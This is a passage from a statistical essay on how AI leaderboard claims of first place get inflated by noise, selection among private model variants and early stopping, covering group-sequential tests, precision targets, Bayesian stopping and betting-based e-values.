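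Some of the falls are too large to be ordinary sampling error. Each later score includes the earlier votes, so the variance of the change is roughly the early score's variance minus the later score's. Qwen 3.8 Max fell by 16 points on the text board, where this method gives a standard deviation of about 4. The falls of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (Max) on the web board were between 2.6 and 2.9 standard deviations. A change of more than 2.5 standard deviations in either direction should happen about once in 80 cases, but it happened in four of these 14, and all four were falls.

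A general drift of the scale is unlikely to have caused the falls. On the web board, Qwen 3.8 Max gained hardly any votes between early September and late November, and its score moved only from 1670 to 1671. On the text board, the long-established Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lost only one or two points between September and mid-November. Selection probably accounts for part of the falls, because a non-Chinese model had to enter the top ten to appear in the tables. The rest may come from changes in the voters, their questions or the models themselves. Wider intervals would have made the early scores look less certain but would not have corrected for such changes.

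The tables could also miss some of the largest falls, because a non-Chinese model disappears from them when it drops out of the top ten. This happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 1486 on the text board in July. Qwen 3.8 Max's fall is visible because IT之家 lists Chinese models further down. IT之家's August headline announced that the model had jumped into the overall top five, but five weeks later it was 22nd. New rivals explain little of this, since its original score would still have put it seventh. Scores near the top of the text board are so close that losing 16 points moved it down the other 15 places.

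Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lost 14 points in one week on the web board. In the table for November 9–15, it was first with 1838 ±21 on 1,215 votes. A week later it was still first, but with 1824 ±16 on 2,042 votes. Taken alone, the 827 additional votes correspond to a score of about 1803, some 35 points lower than the earlier votes gave. A fall of this size is about two standard deviations, so chance could explain it, especially for a model singled out because it ranked first.

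Its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank faster than its score did, from 23 points in the first of these tables to 5 in the second and 2 by November 29. IT之家 had called the 23-point lead a clear advantage, but the interval for the gap was about ±24 points, so a tie was already plausible. Two weeks later, IT之家 described the two models as tied within the margin of error.

### What became of claims to first place

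When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced a leading Arena score of 1501. By July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was in eighth place, with 41,290 votes and a score of 1486 ±4. Newer models had overtaken it, but its own score had also fallen by 15 points, which put the announced score well outside the later interval. Between those dates, Arena changed its vote filters and began counting a new kind of vote, so luck at launch may not explain the whole fall.

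GPT-6 Astra entered the web board in first place in September, 35 points ahead of Fable 5.1, with an interval of about ±29 for the gap. By mid-November, it had dropped to fifth, behind four models that had joined since. It still led Fable 5.1 by 22 points, and the interval had narrowed to ±12. The September table therefore had the two models in the right order but probably overstated the gap between them.

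Arena added Opus 5.5 to its text board on September 25 and Argon on September 30. According to 杨, Opus 5.5 took first place with 1509 points, and Argon overtook it within days with 1525. By late November, their scores had fallen to 1507 and 1520. Argon's lead was then 13 points, with an interval of ±8, which supports ranking it above Opus 5.5. The data don't support Opus 5.5's earlier first place, because two months after its launch it led the older Claude Fable 5 by only 3 points, with an interval of ±7.

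Carbon's first place is as uncertain as it was at the start, because its vote count has stalled.

In these cases, no announced winner later fell behind the rival it had beaten, leaving aside models that joined the board later. But the intervals were too wide to justify some of the claims, and the published leads or scores were often too high. Five or six claims are too few to estimate how often arenas produce false winners, and no number of votes can prove that two models are equal.

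Readers also misjudge the gaps in both directions. In August, IT之家 wrote that Kimi K3 was within the margin of error of Opus 5 (Max) on the web board, but it trailed by 29 points and the interval for the gap was about ±19. Kimi K3 had led that board in mid-July, before Arena added Opus 5 on July 27.

Even a change of label can lead to a second announcement. Neon was third on Arena's text board for November 18, with 1,518 points. Its score had fallen to 1,513 when IT之家 reported its debut on November 23. A week later, IT之家 announced in a headline that "Neon xHigh" had taken third place, and called it a new entry in the article. But it was almost certainly the same entry with a new name, because Neon (High) was no longer in the top ten and the vote totals had barely changed, from 5,555 to 5,611 on the text board and from 2,305 to 2,308 on the web board.

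When an inflated first score falls, it can also lead to a false claim that the model got worse. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, an independent website, downloads Arena's public scores every day and charts each company's highest-rated flagship model. Its stated aim is to expose "hidden nerfing", in which companies secretly make a model worse after launch, and it presents downward trends between releases as degradation. But choosing the highest-rated model tends to select scores inflated by luck. Those scores will usually fall as votes accumulate, even if the company doesn't change the model.

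Other arenas can name a leader sooner. The Chinese video site Bilibili announced one on the day it launched its own arena, in September 2026. Its video creators choose tasks, run several models on them and rank the results, and the site updates the standings in real time. 快科技's *B站上线AI无限竞技场测评榜* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led the opening ranking after coming first in ten creators' tests, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The article mentions no minimum number of tests and no margin of error. Tested against the assumption that two models are equally likely to win, a lead with ten first places is statistically significant only if the rival has two or fewer.

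## Private variants and the choice of the best result

Developers can withdraw an unreleased model that scores badly on Arena, but they can't keep a public model's bad score off the leaderboard. Arena reports the results of anonymous pre-release tests only to the developer, and it lets a developer test several variants. If a developer tests ten and releases the one with the highest score, the public never sees the other nine scores. By its second anniversary in 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

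### Optional stopping by the developer

Private testing lets a developer decide when to stop, so it can submit one variant after another until one scores well. At 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so a variant has about a 6% chance of scoring at least 10 points above its true strength. If the developer tries 27 equally good variants, the chance that at least one does so is 80%.

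This error adds to the error from repeated looks. Suppose a developer's variants are all exactly as good as a rival of known strength. At a single look, each variant has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does is 22%. If the developer instead watches one variant continuously while its votes grow tenfold, the chance is about 16%, half the two-sided figure of 31%. With ten variants watched this way, it is about 80%. Arena reports results only after enough votes have arrived, which would limit this kind of watching, but it doesn't state whether developers can follow a running score.

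### The best of several equal variants

Even without repeated looks, the winner's curse inflates the best variant's score. If k variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that every error is below x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single variant. The largest error therefore has an expected value of

∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

measured in standard errors, where φ is the height of the normal curve. This comes to 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. One standard error is about 347/√n points, under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for the interval, which gives these average overestimates:

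| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The published interval doesn't account for choosing the best of several variants. If ten variants are equally good, a 95% interval around the highest score contains the true score only about 78% of the time. The figure falls to about 50% with 27 variants and about 28% with 50.

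### Counting the hidden variants

The practice became a public controversy in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Most of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 battles in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles did not distort the ranking. The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main arena to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. In a smaller sample from the arena for questions about images, they found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

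The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. For example, several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't see the variants' scores, so they could not show that Meta released the one with the highest score or measure how much it gained. They did establish that Meta had many variants to choose from, which readers of the leaderboard had no way of knowing.

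Singh and colleagues cite rapid changes in first place as further evidence. A Gemini model took the lead on November 14, 2024, OpenAI overtook it on November 20, and a new Gemini version retook the lead a day later. They argue that no company could develop a new model that fast, so Google was probably testing several at once. That is plausible, but the dates don't show whether the new version was better or only scored higher by chance.

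The listed Llama 4 model also differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version to its battles and promised to update its policies.

### Luck or a better model

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Choosing the best of 20 raised the score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, apparently a leftover from an earlier version.)

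Arena replied that the real effect is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, without using the Bradley–Terry model. It also accuses the researchers of confusing choosing the luckiest of several equal variants with choosing one that really is better. Arena regards the second as part of a benchmark's job.

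For equal variants, the two sides' estimates are close. Arena's estimate of 11 points came from a simulation that started from real Arena data. The calculation above gives 14, and an appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, using the approximation √(2 ln k), which is about 24% too high for 50 variants.

Most of the disagreement is about unequal variants. If their true strengths also follow a normal distribution, the winner's advantage splits into a real part and a lucky part. The lucky share equals the share of the total variance that comes from voting noise. For the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each:

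| Standard deviation of true strengths | Winner's score above the family average | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The more the variants differ in true strength, the less luck matters. Arena is right that most of the gain in the last row is a real difference between the variants, which new voters would confirm. Singh and colleagues estimate this gain at 56 points with their approximation and call all of it bias. Their 50-point gain from 20 variants is also mostly real. With 3,000 votes per variant, a gain that large requires true strengths with a standard deviation of about 26 points, and luck would then contribute only about 3 of the 50 points.

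Arena also says in its reply that the effect of private testing is minimal. This is harder to defend, because 11 points was more than the gap between first and second place on the text board in late November 2026. The reply also does not settle who benefits from choosing a better variant. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose the best of several variants, while the stronger family had a single submission. Arena answers that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, within Arena's capacity, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. Even so, a company that can afford to develop many variants has an advantage.

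A variant that really scores better may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard.

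### Tests with real variants

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on Arena itself, entering the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the intervals overlap. The gap is unremarkable because, with intervals of roughly ±21 points on each score, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average and by at least 17 about a quarter of the time.

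Both sides can therefore cite the experiment as support. Arena's intervals correctly showed no distinguishable difference between the copies, but anyone who published only the higher score would have gained several places. With intervals that wide, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

A second test used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This gap has a z of about 2.2, so the versions probably differ in strength. However, the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of the range, and picking extremes would exaggerate the difference.

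### What fresh votes correct

The choice does not bias votes cast after it is made. *SOTA or Luck?*, the study of the winner's curse on leaderboards, demonstrates this on 14 benchmarks. The researchers split each set of tasks in half, chose the leader on one half and rescored it on the other, repeating the split 200 times. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) base a reporting method on the same principle. Developers first fix a shortlist, then choose a winner on one set of data and score it on another.

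An arena gets this benefit in full only if it discards the votes that guided the choice. If it keeps them, the new votes merely dilute the error. With m early votes, f fresh votes and an initial overestimate of b points, the remaining overestimate is about

b × m / (m + f).

For the best of 50 equal variants at 3,000 votes, b is 14 points. After 2,000 fresh votes it is still about 9 points, and it takes 27,000 fresh votes to bring it down to 1.4. Arena is therefore right that the bias tends to zero, but how quickly depends on how many votes the model goes on to receive. Gemini 4 Carbon's vote count stalled soon after its debut. If a model in that position owed its score to a lucky choice among variants, the error would remain. (Whether Google tested several variants of Carbon is not public.)

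Discarding the early votes makes the score noisier because the sample is smaller. In the example with 50 variants and 2,000 fresh votes, the typical error is about 8 points if Arena starts afresh and 9 if it keeps all the votes. With ten variants, keeping all the votes is slightly more accurate, at 7 points against 8, but the score is still biased in the developer's favour.

Arena has discarded early votes at least once. According to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards on July 12, 2026, using only votes collected on or after July 1. The changelog gives no reason.

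### The promised label and the later policy

Before the dispute, Arena listed privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model's launch score could therefore rest entirely on the votes that had led its developer to choose it. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to mark such scores as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 more votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately at the same time.

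The preliminary tag that Arena adopted instead covers more models, because it applies even if the developer tried only one variant. This is an improvement, since the best of ten equal variants already scores about 10 points too high at 3,000 votes. But the tag lacks the promised threshold of 2,000 votes, so readers can't tell how much dilution has occurred when the tag disappears.

Arena has not adopted the paper's most far-reaching proposal, which is to publish the score of every variant it tests. The tag also doesn't show how many variants a developer tried, which matters because a preliminary score chosen as the best of 50 needs much more correction than the score of a single variant.

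### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders can assess how sensitive a published lead is to hidden selection without knowing how many variants the developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead would remain statistically significant. They assume that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results.

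How much error comes from choosing the best variant depends on how similarly chance affects the variants' scores. All variants answer the same benchmark questions, so a set that happens to suit one will often suit the others too, and choosing among them then adds less error. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

The random errors in the scores of Arena's variants appear to be almost independent, because each variant takes part in different battles. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public Arena battles and found that the errors of models from the same company were nearly uncorrelated. Each extra variant therefore adds close to the maximum amount of error. In that data, the first-placed model's lead had a z of 2.47, which passes an ordinary test but not one that corrects for 27 hidden variants. This example is only illustrative,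 since the top two models came from the same company. A lead further down the ranking, with a z of 3.9, remained significant after the correction.

Most leads are too small to pass even the ordinary test, so hidden variants don't matter for them. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring entries failed that test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that choosing the top score from 173 public entries inflates it by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, but the scores alone aren't enough to show it.

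### First place in some category

A developer with only one model can still choose among results, because Arena publishes many rankings. In November 2025, Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields, such as law and medicine, and one for expert questions. It also has separate leaderboards for tasks such as web development, search and documents.

If ten equally good models compete in the eight occupational rankings, and luck in one ranking is independent of luck in the others, each model has a 10% chance of coming first in any given ranking but a 57% chance of coming first in at least one. Most of the ten developers could then truthfully announce a first place.

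Requiring a statistically significant lead makes false wins less likely, but they remain likely when a developer can choose among many results. A model compared with an equally good rival of known strength has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead in any one category and an 18% chance of one in at least one of eight categories. If the developer can also choose among ten private variants, there are 80 comparisons, and the chance of at least one significant lead rises to 87%.

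Small categories produce the largest flukes. Expert questions make up 5.5% of Arena's questions, so a model with 10,000 votes overall would have about 550 in the expert ranking, and its interval would be about ±29 points instead of ±7.

A lead in one category can be real, since a model may be better at legal questions than at programming. Anyone can count the published categories and correct for the number of comparisons, but only Arena and the developer know how many variants were tested privately. In either case, the developer can check a promising result by naming the model and the category, then counting only the votes that arrive afterwards.

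## Planned looks, precision targets and Bayesian stopping

Clinical researchers often need to check a trial before it ends, and since the 1970s they have done so without inflating the false positive rate. They fix the number of looks before the trial starts and require stronger evidence at each look than they would if they tested only once. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design because the data arrive in groups, with a look after each.

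### Dividing the 5% among planned looks

Suppose an evaluator plans to collect 10,000 votes between two models and to check the results after every 2,000. With the usual threshold of 1.96 at each look, the evaluator would wrongly find a difference between two equal models 14.2% of the time. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed starting with a very high threshold and lowering it to 2.04 by the fifth look. Either plan has a total false positive rate of 5%.

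| Votes so far | Pocock threshold | Lead needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.41 | 108 votes | 4.56 | 204 votes |
| 4,000 | 2.41 | 153 votes | 3.23 | 204 votes |
| 6,000 | 2.41 | 187 votes | 2.63 | 204 votes |
| 8,000 | 2.41 | 216 votes | 2.28 | 204 votes |
| 10,000 | 2.41 | 241 votes | 2.04 | 204 votes |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming plan, a model needs the same lead in votes at every look. That lead is only slightly more than the 196 votes that a single look at 10,000 votes would require. At early looks, when fewer votes are in, a model has to win by a wide percentage margin to reach it.

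Pocock's plan ends sooner when one model is far ahead, but it is less sensitive at the final look. A final lead of 220 votes would be significant in a single-look test or under the O'Brien–Fleming plan, but not under Pocock's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, an evaluator must plan for about 23% more votes than a single-look test needs with Pocock's thresholds, and about 3% more with O'Brien–Fleming's.

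Both plans assume that the looks happen on schedule. Lan and DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with a method called alpha spending, in which the evaluator chooses in advance how much of the 5% to use up by each stage. If t is the fraction of the planned votes that have arrived, a spending rule similar to Pocock's plan is

0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

By this rule, the evaluator has spent 1.5% after 2,000 of the 10,000 votes, 2.6% after 4,000, 3.5% after 6,000, and the full 5% at the end. At each look, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the total chance of a false difference so far equals the amount spent. Adding a look at 5,000 votes uses about half of the 0.9 percentage points available between 4,000 and 6,000, and leaves the other half for the look at 6,000. A spending rule similar to the O'Brien–Fleming plan spends less than 0.1% by 4,000 votes and 0.8% by 6,000, which keeps most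 of the 5% for the end.

### What an unplanned look breaks

Adding looks without adjusting the thresholds raises the false positive rate. Suppose the five looks in Pocock's plan show no difference, so the evaluator collects another 2,000 votes and tests once more at 2.41. The false positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.5%. After ten looks it is about 7%, and after twenty about 9.5%. An evaluator who tests continuously between the 2,000th and the 10,000th vote, using the same threshold, has roughly an 11% chance of seeing a false difference.

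One extra look does little damage if its timing doesn't depend on the results, but people usually take extra looks because a result is close. Suppose one of two equal models leads by 206 votes at the fourth look, ten short of the threshold. An evaluator who waits for the fifth look has a 21% chance of declaring that model the winner. If the evaluator follows the count and declares as soon as the lead is large enough, the chance is about 70%. Alpha spending doesn't solve this, because its guarantee holds only if the results don't influence when the looks take place.

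As Patra and Jha note, group-sequential tests keep their guarantees under the monitoring they were designed for. A public leaderboard allows much more monitoring. The evaluator may stick to five looks, but a developer who sees the standings every day can declare a winner on any day. Alpha spending also requires a planned total, which an arena with no end date doesn't have. An arena could set one, such as each model's first 10,000 votes, but it would have none of the 5% error allowance left for later declarations.

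### Planned looks on a fixed benchmark

Group-sequential testing suits benchmarks with a fixed list of questions, where the evaluator decides when to run the next batch. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that answer questions about images. The study used six of the leaderboard's datasets, with 14,400 examples in total, and data on 206 models. Its procedure starts with 600 examples, adds 100 at a time, and tests after every batch with Pocock-type thresholds, so a full run involves up to 139 planned looks.

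The researchers compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models and stopped each comparison as soon as the difference was significant. When the two models were more than 2 points apart on the leaderboard's 100-point scale, the method usually skipped at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs were still undecided at the end. When the researchers also let a comparison stop once the gap was clearly smaller than 2 points, many of these close pairs finished early too, with the difference judged too small to matter.

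The sequential method found a difference between the models in 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a test that always used 1,200 examples. The sequential method could use up to twelve times as many examples, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that 1,200 were too few for many of these pairs. The percentages don't measure how often either method named the wrong model. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many models, so their 5% error rate applies to each pair separately.

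### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who only wants to know how good a model is can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. With a target of ±3 percentage points, the count stops after 1,067 votes if they are split 50–50 and after 1,060 if they are split 54–46. The result therefore has almost no influence on the sample size, and if the evaluator tests for a difference only after stopping, the false positive rate stays close to 5%. By contrast, stopping at significance ends the count when the gap happens to be large.

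This protection applies only to a single look, taken when the precision target is reached. A reader who declares a winner before then, or weeks afterwards, is still choosing when to declare. Precise scores also may not settle a comparison, because when two scores are each known to within ±2.5 points, the gap between them is uncertain by about ±3.5 points.

Precision targets can save a great deal of computation. For a single model's score, Arviv and colleagues found that a 95% interval of ±2.5 points took only about 20% of the examples, a saving of 80%. Averaged over the models, the other targets required:

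| Target | Share of the examples needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about half |

The second half of the benchmark added little precision. One reason is that the overall score weights every dataset equally, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small, noisy ones, and once their questions run out, more questions from the large ones barely help. The researchers conclude that the small datasets should be larger. Stopping when the interval had almost stopped narrowing used 44% fewer examples and widened the half-width by only 0.13 points.

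### Scores near zero or one

Precision targets become risky when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds, because the width of the interval then depends heavily on the results so far. For example, an evaluator might test a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and stop when a 95% interval spans less than 5 percentage points. With the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, the evaluator stops if the first 73 attempts all fail. This happens in 48% of evaluations, all of which report a success rate of zero. A single success among those 73 attempts would have kept the evaluation going until at least the 106th. Runs without an early success therefore end sooner, which biases the comparison with any model whose evaluation went on longer.

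The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) addresses this danger in optstop, an open-source tool for stopping evaluations early. Evaluators often put each question to a model several times because its answers vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool stops repeating a question once the model's success rate on it is known precisely enough, and stops the whole test once the overall score is known precisely enough. The tool measures precision with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a set of starting assumptions. The default is a 97% interval, and the target in the main experiment was a total width of 5 percentage points. The tool can also stop if the interval stops narrowing before it reaches the target.

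When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which gives a rare success more time to appear.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. The tool ran in what AISI's *Optimal stopping* calls shadow mode, recording when it would have stopped but letting the evaluation finish, so that Pilditch could compare the early score with the full one. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. The average saving was 73% with pass-or-fail scoring and 95% with continuous scoring, because a continuous score carries more information. On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early would have changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

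AISI warns that early stopping will save less in evaluations with fewer planned attempts. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether early stopping preserves rankings when models have similar scores. Pilditch checked rankings by comparing versions of one model limited to answers of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The versions with the longest and shortest limits scored 0.6 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, so any sensible method would have ranked them correctly.

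None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard for rare successes, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The error was in the opposite direction from the Wilson example, probably because the tool's starting assumptions centre on a success rate of 50% and pull estimates from small samples upwards. In this simulation the safeguard applied below 10%, not the default 1%, so the default might not have caught a run with an estimate of 2.7%.

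A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In another simulation by Pilditch, with no early stopping, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The likely cause is that they account for the randomness in a model's answers but not for the choice of questions. These two sources contributed equally to the error in the simulated data, so an interval that omits one is too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the true value about 82% of the time. The omission matters little if a claim concerns only the questions the model answered, but it matters more if the claim concerns the model's general ability or if the tool stops before reaching every question. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees an interval's width, not its accuracy.

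### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Pilditch justifies repeated checks of the interval by the Bayesian view that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to the evidence. Significance tests, however, depend on the stopping plan. In a small example, model A wins 9 of 12 votes against model B. One analyst had planned to collect 12 votes, and another had planned to stop at B's third win. If the models are equal, the first analyst's chance of a result at least this favourable to A is 7.3%. The second analyst's is 3.3%, because that plan allows different outcomes. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the same 12 votes are therefore significant only for the second analyst.

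Many statisticians find it absurd that the stopping plan should change the evidence from the same votes. For any assumed chance p that A wins a vote, the probability of the data is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under either plan. According to the likelihood principle, two sets of data with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) traces this principle through the different schools of statistics. Bayesians generally accept it, but statisticians who judge a method by how often it misleads people do not, because the rate of misleading results depends on the plan.

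Bayesian tests compare hypotheses through the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If a hypothesis allows many possible gaps, the analyst averages over them with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each gap was before the data were seen. Multiplying the odds before the data by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, the odds after the data. The stopping rule does not affect this calculation because the votes determine whether the count stops, so the probability of stopping given those votes is 1 under both hypotheses and cancels.

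*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) quotes the boldest version of this view, from Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963): "it is entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven".

Rouder defended the same position in 2014 with a simulation that de Heide and Grünwald repeated and extended in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). Half of the 40,000 simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had effects drawn from the prior. Each experiment continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. The odds remained calibrated despite optional stopping. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of an effect, about ten had a real effect for every one that did not.

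### Right on average over the prior

Rouder's simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations and used a common default prior. With ten observations per experiment, the posterior odds were somewhat miscalibrated. When they let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations, the odds were badly miscalibrated, and those from experiments that stopped early were much too strong. Other fixed effects gave similar results.

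A Bayesian could reply that nobody promised calibration for any single effect. De Heide and Grünwald answer that few analysts really believe their priors. The default prior in this test gives effects of six standard deviations or more a probability above 5%. In their example, this is like giving a new fertiliser the same chance of making two-metre corn grow to eight metres. Analysts choose such priors for convenience, so it is fair to ask how the method performs when the prior is wrong.

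On a leaderboard, the choice of prior can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, A won 535 of its first 1,000 votes against an equal rival. If the prior treats every share of votes from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the Bayes factor is about 2.2 to 1 in favour of a tie. That prior puts half its weight on leads of more than 190 points, which are very rare among close rivals. With the same votes, a prior under which gaps are typically about 20 points gives a Bayes factor of 3.2 to 1 in favour of a difference.

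Early stopping makes a bad prior more harmful. Suppose an analyst bases the prior on the whole leaderboard, where gaps have a standard deviation of 100 points, and declares a winner once the probability that one model is better reaches 97.5%. At most 2.5% of these declarations should then name the weaker model. But if the analyst applies the method to close rivals at the top, whose true gaps have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the results depend on when the look takes place:

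| Votes at the look | Declarations that name the weaker model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

With enough votes, the data outweigh the prior and the guarantee of Bayesian stopping holds. But an analyst who stops at the first convincing result often stops before collecting that many votes.

Even with a correct prior, declarations about close pairs can often be wrong. If gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points and the analyst checks the results after 1,000 votes, fewer than 2.5% of all declarations will be wrong, but among pairs 1 point apart, about 38% of declarations will be. The overall rate stays low because such pairs are rare under the prior and seldom produce a declaration.

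Hendriksen and colleagues separate three claims that the two sides often confuse. The first is that the posterior odds don't depend on the stopping rule. This is true if the prior doesn't depend on it either, but some default priors change with the planned sample size. The second is that the odds are calibrated, which holds on average over the prior. The third is that the false positive rate stays under control. If the null hypothesis is exact, such as that A and B each have a one-half chance of winning every vote, the Bayes factor against it is also an e-value, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. In an arena, the hypothesis that two models are equal doesn't specify the strengths of the others, so the 5% limit generally holds only on average over a prior for those strengths.

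That limit applies to the Bayes factor, not to every Bayesian method. With a very spread-out prior, a 95% credible interval is nearly the same as the fixed-sample interval. An analyst who keeps checking it and declares a winner the first time it excludes a tie will find false differences about as often as one who repeats ordinary tests.

### Which side is right about leaderboards

The Bayesian argument is reasonable for someone who can see every vote. The votes don't become weaker evidence because a developer checked them daily, and no outsider could find out how often it did. A realistic prior also pulls a surprising early lead back towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration from stopping on a lucky run. But the argument requires all the data up to the stopping point, so it doesn't justify testing ten private variants and showing only one, since the other nine results are part of the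 evidence.

Their critics are right about public declarations. Readers of a leaderboard share no prior, and the developer who makes the claim benefits from choosing a favourable one. Most disputes over first place also involve models a few points apart, where a guarantee averaged over gaps of every size is least informative. Hendriksen and colleagues suggest judging by the purpose of the analysis. A Bayes factor with an approximate prior can be good enough for exploratory work, such as deciding which variant a developer should study next. When money or health depends on the result, they expect most researchers to want error limits that hold for every case the null hypothesis allows. Money depends on the result when a company picks a supplier because of an announced first place.

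## Confidence sequences and e-values

Group-sequential plans need a schedule of looks at the data and a planned total sample size, and a public leaderboard has neither. Anytime-valid methods don't need either, because their error guarantee covers all looks together, no matter who looks, how often, or why they stop. The simplest such method is a test set up as a gambling game.

### Betting on one model

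Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether voters prefer model A to model B. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each vote, stakes a fraction λ of it on A at even odds. A vote for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ, and a vote for B multiplies it by 1 − λ. After W votes for A and L votes for B, the gambler has

(1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L.

If each voter chooses A with probability p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(2p − 1). When A is no better than B, p is at most one half, so this average is at most 1 and the gambler can't expect to profit. When A is better, a sensible bet makes money in the long run. A large increase in the gambler's wealth is therefore evidence that A is better.

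The strength of that evidence can be measured with Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. In a game that doesn't favour the gambler, the probability of ever turning 1 unit into c units is at most 1/c. For 20 units it is at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

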